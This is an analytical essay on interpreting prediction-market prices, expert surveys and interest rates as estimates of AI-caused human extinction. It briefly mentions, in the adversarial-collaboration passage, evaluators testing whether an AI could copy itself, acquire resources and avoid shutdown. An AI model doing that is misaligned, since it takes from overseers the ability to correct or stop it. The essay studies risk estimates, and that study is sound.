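Here √*k* is the number of shares of each kind that the pool holds when the price is 50%. Moving the price from 14% to 30% costs Ṁ25 in a small pool, where √*k* is 100, and Ṁ2,512 in a large one, where √*k* is 10,000. Markets that open at a price other than 50% use a weighted version of the rule. This changes the amounts, but the same price move still costs a hundred times as much in a pool a hundred times larger.

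| Price move | Hanson's rule, b = 1,000 | Manifold's rule, pool of 100 | Manifold's rule, pool of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% to 30% | 206 | 25 | 2,512 |
| 14% to 5% | 1,030 | 188 | 18,804 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 2,303 | 2,166 | 216,571 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 9 | 7 | 689 |

An order book has no such formula, because the cost depends on what other people are offering. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) shows the offers on 7 May 2025 for a Kalshi contract about US inflation. Only $33.60 worth of YES was available at 32 cents, but another $3,336 worth was available at 33 cents. Somebody spending $3,000 would therefore have moved the price by only one cent, provided nobody withdrew an offer first.

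### Thirteen suspects and nine traders

Manifold's market *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* had nine traders on 9 May 2026, with Ṁ325 of liquidity and Ṁ496 in bets. Anthropic led at 55%, followed by OpenAI at 48% and Google at 35%. The thirteen answers added up to 365%.

The prices in this market can add up to more than 100% because more than one answer can be correct. If several AI systems jointly cause the extinction, every organization whose system was necessary counts as responsible. Taken literally, the prices imply that traders expect between three and four of the thirteen organizations to be responsible.

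Much of that total probably comes from the starting prices, though. Ṁ325 split equally among thirteen answers gives each a pool of 25. An answer that opens at 50% stays there until somebody bets on it, so thirteen untouched answers would add up to 650%. A reader who saw 50% beside Microsoft might think traders gave it an even chance of being responsible, when no one had bet on it.

On 19 April, the Manifold market had eight traders, Ṁ446 in bets, and OpenAI at 24%. Over the next three weeks, one more trader joined, the total bet rose by Ṁ50, and OpenAI's price doubled to 48%. Nvidia, Amazon and a decentralized open-source project each fell from 28% to 20%, and Microsoft fell from 20% to 15%. Five bets of Ṁ10 in pools of 25 would produce all five changes, to the nearest percentage point. The 48% price therefore probably reflects one person's Ṁ10 bet more than the market's overall view of OpenAI.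 The question also matters only if nobody is left to collect the winnings.

In Kalshi's $8.7 million market on which company would have the best AI at the end of 2026, by contrast, a $10 bet would be unlikely to change the price. Prices there are also constrained because only one company can win. If YES shares in all the companies together cost less than a dollar, a trader can buy the whole set for a guaranteed profit, so the prices can't stray far from a total of 100%. When a market's answers are independent, their prices can correctly add up to any total, so the total can't reveal a bad price.

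### How long a random bet stays in the price

A price that is easy to move is less of a problem if other traders quickly move it back. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested whether they do. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they took 817 Manifold markets and randomly chose whether to raise each price by five percentage points, lower it by five, or leave it alone. Their bets contained no information, so well-informed traders should have moved the prices back.

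The markets that Rasooly and Rozzi pushed up started 10 points apart from the markets they pushed down. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.9 after 60 days in the markets that had not yet resolved. They attribute this persistence to people learning from prices. A trader without a firm estimate of her own sees 35% instead of 30%, supposes that someone has information she lacks, and raises her estimate a little.

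The experiment also shows which figures on a market's page are worth looking at. In the first week, traders closed 33% of the gap in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in the rest. They closed 31% in markets with higher total trading volume and 19% in those with lower volume. The difference was largest for recent activity, with 51% in markets where somebody had bet during the previous day and 19% where nobody had. Only this difference was statistically significant at the 5% level.

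Trader count, volume and liquidity can each mislead on their own. People who bet once and never came back still count as traders, two people trading back and forth can produce high volume, and a market with plenty of liquidity but no trades keeps its creator's opening price. A price deserves the most trust when many people have traded, some of them in the past week, and moving it would cost a lot.

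Long-range AI markets would probably have done worse than the average market in this experiment. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets with fewer than ten traders and those that would not resolve by the end of 2025, which would exclude both the nine-trader market and Dillard's. They suspect that very long-run markets are easier to manipulate. Prices recovered by 47% in a week when Metaculus had the same question and by 23% when it didn't, though the difference could be chance. For many questions about the end of humanity, traders have few outside estimates to compare with the price.

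The problem also occurred with real money. In a smaller follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by four points in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, at an average cost of $15.72 per market. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, but the follow-up was too small to confirm this.

Blatant attempts to move a price are easier to notice and reverse than subtle ones. *PSA predictions markets often have very low liquidity*, a LessWrong discussion, describes a Manifold market that returned to 4% after somebody pushed it up. The market had 78 traders and Ṁ48,000 of liquidity, which is a lot for Manifold. The commenter who gave the example conceded that a real attacker might make several small bets instead.

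Bots do a large share of the trading on Manifold. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), most were simple programs that bought when a price fell far enough or traded on the difference between nearly identical markets. Because such programs detect only price changes, they can reverse the effect of an informed bet as well as that of a clumsy attempt to manipulate the price.

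The suspicion that a market is being manipulated can do damage even if no one is manipulating it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) ran an experiment in which participants playing managers could base decisions on market prices. When the managers suspected manipulation, they trusted the prices less and chose worse policies.

### Why prices stick at 1%

Kalshi's contracts trade in whole cents from 1 to 99, so the lowest probability they can show is 1%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 0.1% can buy NO at 99 cents but cannot push the implied probability below 1%.

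Her profit from doing so is tiny. During the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged people who accepted an offer a fee of

0.07 × P × (1 − P)

dollars per contract, rounding the total up to the next cent. If she buys 100 NO shares at 99 cents, she pays $99 plus a 7-cent fee. She makes 93 cents if she wins and loses $99.07 if she doesn't. With a 0.1% chance of losing, her expected profit is 83 cents, or 0.84%. A savings account at 4% would earn that in about eleven weeks, without the risk. If she bought just one share, the fee would round up to a cent and take the whole of her possible profit.

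Manifold's prices can go below 1%, but pushing them there is expensive. In a pool of 100, a skeptic needs Ṁ2,166 to lower the price from 1% to 0.1%, and she gains only Ṁ7 if she is right. Anyone can then put the price back up to 1% for Ṁ7. (Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost them over Ṁ200 to move, which mostly removed markets with prices near 0% or 100%.)

When a few bettors enjoy backing unlikely outcomes, the lopsided cost of betting against those outcomes keeps low prices too high. This probably affects the 1% answers in Yudkowsky's market on okay outcomes. A price of 1% is therefore weak evidence that traders think the chance is as high as 1%. Many may think it is far lower but see no point in betting against it.

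### 630 questions to tell 1% from 0.1%

With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, compared with 8 million at 0.1%. To find out which probability is more accurate, a researcher would need many similar questions that have already resolved.

Suppose an analyst collects *N* independent questions that traders priced at 1%, and none of the events happened. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of that would be 0.99ᴺ, which falls below 5% when *N* reaches 299. But even if the true rate were 0.1%, there would be a 26% chance of at least one event among 299 questions, and one event would leave her unable to rule out a true rate of 1%.

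A more dependable test takes about 630 questions. If three or more of the events happened, she concludes that the rate is 1%, and otherwise that it is 0.1%. At a true rate of 1%, she should expect about six events and has a 5% chance of seeing fewer than three. At 0.1% she should expect fewer than one, and has a 3% chance of seeing three or more. This only chooses between two rates that differ by a factor of ten. Measuring a rate near 1% to within a tenth of a point, with 95% confidence, would take

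1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.001²,

or about 38,000 questions.

The questions also have to be independent. Six hundred contracts on one election night may all fail together because of a single polling error, in which case they provide little more information than one contract would. Kalshi lists enough cheap contracts on unrelated subjects to avoid this problem. Extinction by AI has no resolved cases that could have gone either way, because researchers could only ever record survival.

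### How often cheap contracts win

Bürgi and colleagues have some of the best evidence on low prices. They collected 313,972 prices from Kalshi between 2021 and April 2025, counting both sides of each trade. The prices came from 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events, all in the last ten days before a market closed. About a third were 10 cents or less. On average, buyers at those prices lost more than 60% of their money, while buyers at over 50 cents made a small profit.

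The *favourite-longshot bias* is the tendency of unlikely outcomes to be priced too high and likely ones too low. When an outcome is unlikely, a small error in probability can cause heavy losses. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses its buyers 40% on average, although its price is off by only two percentage points. A 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time earns them about 3%.

Other Kalshi data suggest a milder bias. In *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, a summary of 72.1 million trades from 2021 to 2025, jonbecker reports that 5-cent contracts won 4.18% of the time, so their buyers lost about 16%. Buyers of YES at 1 cent lost 41% on average, which implies that about 0.6% of those bets won. The two analyses probably differ because Bürgi and colleagues took at most one price a day from each contract, so a rarely traded contract could count as much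 as a heavily traded one. In both analyses, Kalshi's cheapest contracts won less often than their prices implied.

Bürgi and colleagues divided the contracts into fifths by trading volume and found the bias in every fifth. It was strongest in the least-traded fifth but did not weaken steadily with volume across the other four. It also appeared in every calendar year, though there are signs that it had weakened by 2025.

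A model in which traders disagree moderately and slightly overestimate small probabilities can reproduce the bias. Fees also contribute. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows that they can produce a form of it in a market whose price would otherwise equal the true probability. Kalshi's fee formula, for example, charged buyers about 7% of their stake at 1 cent and less than 0.1% at 99 cents, before rounding.

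Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied contracts on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. In July 2026, a trader who bet against every temperature range priced at 10 cents or less, one to two days ahead, would have won 97.8% of 11,924 bets and still lost 0.13% before fees. Those low prices were therefore about right. The larger errors were in contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents, which were about ten points too expensive six hours before the day's peak. The test covers one month and one kind of contract, but it is a reason not to assume that every cheap contract is overpriced by the same amount.

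Rasooly and Rozzi report that Manifold was well calibrated as of November 2023. For example, markets priced near 40% had resolved YES about 40% of the time. This is reassuring about mid-range prices, but a tenfold error in a very low price can be almost invisible on a calibration chart, because 1% and 0.1% are less than a percentage point apart.

### What a hockey record says about extinction

A platform's record depends heavily on what people were betting on. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and measured how far prices had to be stretched or compressed to match what happened. He fitted the equation

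ln[q ÷ (1 − q)] = a + b × ln[p ÷ (1 − p)],

where *p* is the price and *q* is how often the event occurred. When *a* is zero, a slope *b* of 1 means that prices were right, and a slope above 1 means that they were too close to 50%.

For Kalshi contracts with more than a month to run, the slope was 1.73 in politics, 1.20 in finance and 0.96 in entertainment. If *a* is zero, a price of 14% would correspond to a true chance of about 4% in politics, 10% in finance and 15% in entertainment. Nobody knows which of these subjects Dillard's market most resembles, if any. Le also left out prices below 5 cents, so his slopes provide no direct evidence about a price of 1%.

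Calibration can change within a single game. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied 23 million Kalshi trades on American basketball, baseball and ice hockey. Between half an hour and four hours before the end of a hockey game, prices matched results closely. In the last ten minutes, teams priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won. A trader who had checked calibration only in mid-game would have badly misjudged the same contracts an hour later.

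Moshrefi found that *parlays*, bets that pay only if several teams all win, cost more than the product of the single-game prices, even when those prices were accurate. The excess grew with the number of teams. Many AI questions also require several things to happen, such as AGI arriving, escaping control and killing everyone.

If calibration can shift between the middle and end of a hockey game, a good record on hockey probably can't show that a forecast about 2100 is reliable. Sports traders can look up how often a team comes back from two goals down, and those who are consistently wrong lose money and may leave. Traders on AI extinction have no past cases to look up, and they lose no money on their mistakes while the market stays open.

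Even a century of new data would not fully solve this, because a platform can only record NO resolutions to questions about human extinction. If Manifold ran a new market every year on whether AI would kill everyone within twelve months, and priced it at 1% each time, the price would look too high after every year that people survived. If AI did kill everyone, nobody would be left to record the YES that could show the price was too low.

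### What a subsidy can buy

A sponsor can make a thin market more reliable by paying for liquidity. Under Hanson's rule, someone who opens a yes/no market at 50% can lose at most *b* ln 2, or 693 when *b* is 1,000, however many people trade. That money gives informed traders an expected profit, and they don't need to find someone to take the other side. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) explains that the rule suits quiet markets because it works as a market maker when many people trade but still works with a single trader, as an ordinary scoring rule that rewards her for stating her real belief.

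The reward depends on how wrong the price was. A trader who moves the price from *p₀* to her own belief *q* expects to gain

b × {q ln(q ÷ p₀) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q) ÷ (1 − p₀)]}.

Subsidies are a very expensive way to find out whether a low price is ten times too high. With *b* at 1,000, someone who corrects 14% to 30% expects to make 85, while someone who corrects 1% to 0.1% has to stake 2,303 and expects to make less than 7. To offer an expert an expected $1,000 for the second correction, the sponsor would have to set *b* to about $148,000, and the expert would have to stake about $342,000.

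AI traders might correct low prices for a smaller reward. Astral Codex Ten quotes a suggestion by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, that a $50 subsidy too small to interest people would attract thousands of AIs. If the market starts at 50% and the sponsor can lose at most $50, *b* is about 72, and correcting a price from 1% to 0.1% is worth 49 cents. That might be enough for a program that costs very little to run, as long as its owner could afford to tie up $166 until the market resolved.

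On a question about 2100, the wait would make even those 49 cents nearly worthless. A subsidy might also make some errors last longer. Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that a price shock of a given size would last longer in a very high-value market, because reversing it takes more money. They add that other traders might take the expensive bet behind the shock as a sign of inside knowledge. If the subsidy attracts no traders, the page will show a large liquidity figure beside a probability that is only the sponsor's opening guess.

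## Comparing market figures with expert forecasts and interest rates

The track record of past markets cannot confirm that a price on human extinction is accurate, but the price can be compared with forecasts from people who did not bet on the event. These forecasts avoid some of the problems with market prices, since nobody has to lock money away until 2100 and wealthier participants don't get more weight. The price can also be compared with interest rates. Bond investors stake far more money on the next few decades than prediction-market traders do, and they would demand higher interest rates if they expected either an AI boom or extinction.

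### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. (FRI's publications disagree on which group had 80 members and which had 89.) According to a summary that Hadshar wrote with FRI, the organizers wanted to reward persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The tournament had four stages:

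1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
2. They discussed the questions in teams, superforecasters with superforecasters and specialists with specialists, and could revise their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read another team's arguments, and everyone entered a final forecast.

FRI could pay people for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. For more distant questions, it used reciprocal scoring, paying people for predicting one another's answers.

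The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. Metaculus has AI questions with the same thresholds and 2100 deadline, so the figures are unusually easy to compare.

| Event before 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Domain experts, 2022 | Metaculus, 2025–26 | Manifold, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
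| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | About 9% | – |
| Extinction through AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 14% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 1% | – |

The figures in the first three columns are medians, except the 9%, which comes from multiplying two Metaculus forecasts. Metaculus's 1% is for an outcome in which nobody survives. Manifold's 14% is the price in Dillard's market, which is about AI "wiping out" humanity and so is close to the tournament's definition.

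The Metaculus forecast falls between those of the two tournament groups on both AI questions. Manifold's price is nearly five times the domain experts' median and 37 times the superforecasters'. Some of that excess comes from comparing a price with a median and from the long wait for a payout, rather than from opinions about AI.

The three sets of medians give similar rough chances that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, at 18% for superforecasters, 25% for domain experts and 23% for Metaculus. These figures come from dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe, which is only approximate because a different person may be in the middle each time. The groups disagree much more about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. For Manifold's 14% extinction figure to fit the same pattern, its traders would have to put the chance of an AI catastrophe before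 2100 between 56% and 78%.

The dates match less closely than the definitions do. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Metaculus figures are three or four years newer. Someone who gave a low figure in 2022 might well give a different one now.

### Four months of argument

The organizers hoped that discussion would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together. In Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, Scott Alexander describes the plan as combining specialists' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at prediction, with team prizes to encourage honesty. But the forecasts did not converge, and the specialists stayed more worried about most of the risks.

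Readers of his post who said they had taken part in the tournament were unimpressed by some of the superforecasters and by how FRI had run it. The tournament also had 172 questions, too many for anyone to research each one thoroughly. On questions about the distant future, reciprocal scoring could reward a participant for entering a low figure that she didn't believe.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later, smaller FRI project that helps show whether more effort would have closed the gap. FRI recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI. The "concerned" group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 with answers that ought to change their minds.

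Neither group moved much toward the other. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap of 20 percentage points by only about one point. Poor effort in the original tournament is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement, although 22 people are a small and unusual sample.

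The two groups were much closer on a longer timescale. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40%, and the skeptics 30%, that within a thousand years AI would have severe negative effects on humanity, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Some people who give tiny probabilities for 2100 evidently think AI could go very badly later, so a low figure for 2100 can come from someone who expects powerful AI to arrive slowly and doesn't show that they think it would be safe.

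### How the tournament's shorter forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This removes one common reason for preferring the superforecasters' figures on extinction, namely that they are supposed to be better forecasters in general.

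Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities the two groups gave to four results that AI systems later achieved. Three are scores on standard tests of language models, and the fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

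| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The domain experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results are far from independent, because someone who underestimated the general pace of AI in 2022 would have been wrong about all four. Multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress, but that overstates the evidence because it counts what is mostly one large surprise as four separate ones.

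That surprise is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than superforecasters did in 2022. It has less bearing on whether such an AI would kill people. FRI found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Someone who thinks the superforecasters were wrong only about how fast AI would advance might raise their 0.38% estimate somewhat. To reach the experts' 3%, she would also need a reason to think the superforecasters underestimated the danger.

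### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has run four surveys of people who publish in the main AI conferences and journals. The first three had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The newest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024, before much of the recent progress.

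In the survey's most quoted question, respondents estimate the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In the newest edition the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey.

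The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about an eighth. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their answers. Across the three versions of the question in the newest survey, 51% of respondents gave a figure of at least 10%. If 2% of the respondents had answered 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have been below 10%.

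The answers also vary widely. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by Hanania, reports that in the newest survey a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania concludes that an outsider has no expert consensus to defer to. That is right about the exact figure, but three quarters of the respondents gave at least 1%, which most people would consider alarming for an outcome this bad.

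None of the main markets uses the survey's definition. The survey's term "disempowerment" covers futures in which everyone survives but people permanently lose control, and the main version of its question has no deadline. Putting the researchers' 10% beside Dillard's 14% would compare a broad outcome at any time with a narrow one by 2100. The researchers would presumably give extinction alone a lower figure than 10%, but their answers to this question don't show how much lower.

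### How wording and invitations change the answer

In 2023, AI Impacts asked about extinction using four different wordings. According to its *FAQ*, the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. This is a narrower event than AI causing extinction or disempowerment in any way, so a consistent person can't give it a higher probability. Different people answered the different versions, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers. The unpacking effect probably explains the higher median, since this wording names a particular route to disaster.

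Wording has an even larger effect on dates. Researchers in the newest survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and fully automate every *occupation* by 2098. The two events sound almost the same, but the dates are 56 years apart. The gap was 69 years in 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). AI Impacts thinks the definitions and the way it asked the questions explain part of the gap, but it doesn't know why the rest is so large.

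Someone could cite the first date to argue that researchers expect AGI well before a market's deadline, or the second to argue that most of them don't. If a question depends on AGI arriving by 2040, which of the two descriptions a forecaster has in mind may affect her answer as much as her beliefs about danger.

Who answers a survey is just as important. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for its newest survey and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the previous edition, which had a response rate of 15%.

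About 760 people, or 4% of those invited, gave a probability of at least 10%. The true share among everyone invited would be 4% if all the nonrespondents would have given less than 10%, and 96% if they would all have given 10% or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but a moderate bias in who replied would be enough to change the headline result. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be about 34% instead of the 51% found among respondents, and the median would be below 10%.

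AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by telling people little about the subject before they agreed to take part. In 2023, it found that most of the groups of researchers it compared had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about differences between, say, students and professors, but it can't show whether professors who were worried about AI replied as often as those who weren't, because the views of people who didn't reply are unknown. Researchers at the leading AI companies are also probably underrepresented among those invited, because they now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

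People who choose to attend events about AI risk give far higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that used a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. The organizers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led people to imagine AI development without any new safeguards. At a February 2026 meeting of leading figures in AI safety, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

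Small changes to the question can't plausibly explain why the medians range from 5% to 50%. Differences in who was surveyed probably explain more of it.

### Other expert panels

A looser definition of catastrophe can produce much larger figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the risks each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if AI development continues as usual. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The FRI tournament's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 times the study's death threshold. A severe cyberattack could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone, so these figures don't contradict the tournament's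 2.13%.

FRI now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts repeatedly. Its members expect faster progress than the public does. According to Portfolio, the experts think generative AI could assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%. But the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

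The panel's members disagree widely even about achievements that people could check. In 2025, FRI asked them how likely AI was to solve, by 2040, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famously hard mathematical problems with $1 million prizes. A quarter of the experts said about 81% or higher, and another quarter said about 30% or lower. Disagreement about what AI will be able to do may therefore explain some of the disagreement about whether it will be dangerous.

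### Interest rates as an indirect market

Saving means giving up something today in exchange for more later. If people expect to be dead or fabulously rich in twenty years, they have less reason to save, and borrowers will have to offer them a higher interest rate. Economists write this as

r = ρ + δ + γg,

where *r* is the interest rate after inflation. Each term on the right is a reason to prefer a dollar now. ρ (rho) is impatience, the extent to which people would rather have things sooner even if nothing else changed. δ (delta) is the yearly risk of extinction, since a dollar saved is useless to someone who doesn't live to spend it. *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a 1% rise in consumption makes an extra dollar worth about 1% less.

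The table uses invented numbers, with γ at 1.

| What investors expect | ρ | δ | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A future much like today | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Very fast growth thanks to AI | 1% | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| Ordinary growth, with a high risk of extinction | 1% | 8% | 2% | 11% |

An 11% interest rate could mean that investors expect AI to make everyone rich or that they expect it to kill everyone soon. An observer therefore could not tell from even a dramatic rise in rates whether investors thought AI would go well.

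*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses interest rates to argue that investors don't expect such a technology soon. It suggests that transformative AGI could easily raise world output tenfold from about $100 trillion a year. If that took twenty years, growth would average about 12% a year. Interest rates should already be high if investors expected this growth. They should also be high if investors expected a disaster, because people would want to spend their wealth while they could.

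Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish develop the argument in a 2024 working paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They support it with data from many countries showing that long-term rates after inflation tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. In an earlier essay, they argued that long-term rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI, good or bad, within 30 years. They wrote that anyone confident that transformative AI would arrive in that time should see an enormous opportunity to profit.

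### How much risk could hide in a bond price

"Not expecting" is weaker than it sounds. Suppose there is a probability *q* that money will be worthless by the time a bond pays out in *T* years, either because everyone is dead or because everyone has all they want. If nothing else changes, investors will pay only 1 − *q* times as much for the bond, and its yearly interest rate rises by

−ln(1 − q) ÷ T.

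| Chance that money becomes worthless before the bond pays | Rise in 10-year rate (points) | Rise in 30-year rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| 14% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23 | 7.7 |

If bond investors believed Dillard's 14% and spread the risk evenly over the years to 2100, interest rates would be only about 0.2 percentage points higher. Metaculus's 2% would add about 0.03 points, and long-term rates often move by more than that in a day. Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't think transformative AI is nearly certain to arrive soon, but almost no evidence on whether the probability of extinction by 2100 is 0.38%, 3% or 14%, the respective estimates of superforecasters, domain experts and Manifold traders.

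Expected growth also raises interest rates less when it is uncertain. Take a 30-year bond in the world of the earlier example, with a rate of 3%. If investors were sure that growth would jump from 2% to 10% halfway through, the rate would be 7%. If they gave the jump a 50% chance, the rate would be about 4.4%, which is below the 5% midpoint. The bond's payout is worth more to its owner if the boom doesn't happen, because she will then be poorer. Its price therefore gives extra weight to futures without the boom, as does the price of a bet on AI bringing abundance.

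Uncertainty can even push rates down. People who don't know whether AI will make them rich or take their jobs may save more as a precaution. Under standard assumptions, this subtracts

½γ²σ²

from the interest rate, where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of yearly consumption growth. With γ at 2, raising σ from 2% to 10% lowers the rate by about 1.9 points. That would almost cancel the effect of a 50% chance of money becoming worthless within 30 years.

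### Who would act on the belief?

A common objection is that investors who expect transformative AI have little to gain by betting on it, because if they are right, they will soon be dead or so rich that the profit hardly matters. The same problem lowers the price of YES in a market on extinction.

Chow and colleagues make the good reply that an investor can profit before AI arrives. Suppose a bond will pay $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. At a rate of 2%, it costs about $55. An investor who expects rates to rise can borrow the bond and sell it. If others come to share her view and the rate rises to 4%, the price falls to about $31, and she can buy the bond back and keep the $24 difference. A pessimist can also borrow at today's low rates and spend the money while she is alive, as Yudkowsky did on a small scale in his bet with Caplan.

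The first strategy works only if other investors change their minds in time, so a trader who is right about 2045 could lose money for fifteen years before anyone agrees with her. The second requires a lender, and few people can borrow large sums for decades without collateral such as a house. Pension funds and insurers hold a great deal of long-term debt to match the payments they have promised, not because of their views on AI. A small group of investors with unusual beliefs might move the bond market less than an equally small group moves a market on Manifold.

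Interest rates also have many other causes. An aging population may save more, a government with a large deficit borrows more, and central banks buy and sell bonds. Investors may accept a low return on government debt because it is safe. A rise of half a point could easily come from any of these, so nobody could confidently attribute it to AI. This is much less of a problem for a very large effect. If investors were nearly certain of 10% growth within a few years, other influences would have to lower long-term rates by several points at the same time to hide the effect.

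Share prices might help to show whether investors expect very fast growth or fear extinction, because in the simplest model only the fear of extinction lowers the price they pay for each dollar of dividends. In that model, a share whose dividends grow with the economy costs 1 ÷ (r − g) times its yearly dividend, where r is the interest rate and g is the growth rate. In the table of invented futures, that is 100 times for both ordinary and very fast growth, but only 11 times when there is an 8% yearly risk of extinction. The 100 is unrealistically high because the model ignores the ordinary risks of owning shares.

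In practice the comparison is much harder, because AI would not affect all companies equally. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* points out that shares in businesses AGI could replace would fall, while AGI assets and their complements would rise. An investor might sell an airline's shares because she fears extinction or because she thinks AI will produce a better airline.

### What bond yields did when new models came out

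In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how US bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at its current price. Looking at changes avoids some of the problems with looking at the level of interest rates, because population aging and government deficits don't change much in the few weeks around a release and so are unlikely to explain a sudden move.

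Long-term yields fell on average after the releases, but they should have risen if each release had convinced investors that transformative AI was closer. The declines were statistically significant, lasted for weeks, and were largest for bonds with many years to run. They occurred in ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds. The fall in inflation-protected yields suggests that investors were not merely expecting lower inflation.

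Andrews and Farboodi interpret the declines with a model similar to the equation above. The releases may have led investors to expect slower consumption growth, or to think that extreme outcomes such as extinction or an end to scarcity were less likely. A new AI model could have either effect if investors had hoped for something more powerful, or if it reassured them that progress was gradual. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that changes in uncertainty about growth caused the declines.

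Under the interest-rate formula, a small change in belief could affect yields. Suppose investors give a 14% chance that money will be worthless within 30 years, and a release lowers the 30-year yield by 0.1 percentage points. If a change in that belief explained the whole drop, the chance would have fallen to about 11%. An observer still couldn't tell whether investors had become less afraid of extinction or less hopeful about abundance.

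The sample is also small, because those two years had a limited number of major releases. Bond yields respond to inflation figures, central-bank announcements and wars, so one unrelated announcement close to a release can affect the average. Investors could also often anticipate a release. Yields would then have moved beforehand, and the reaction on the day would reflect only how the model compared with their expectations.
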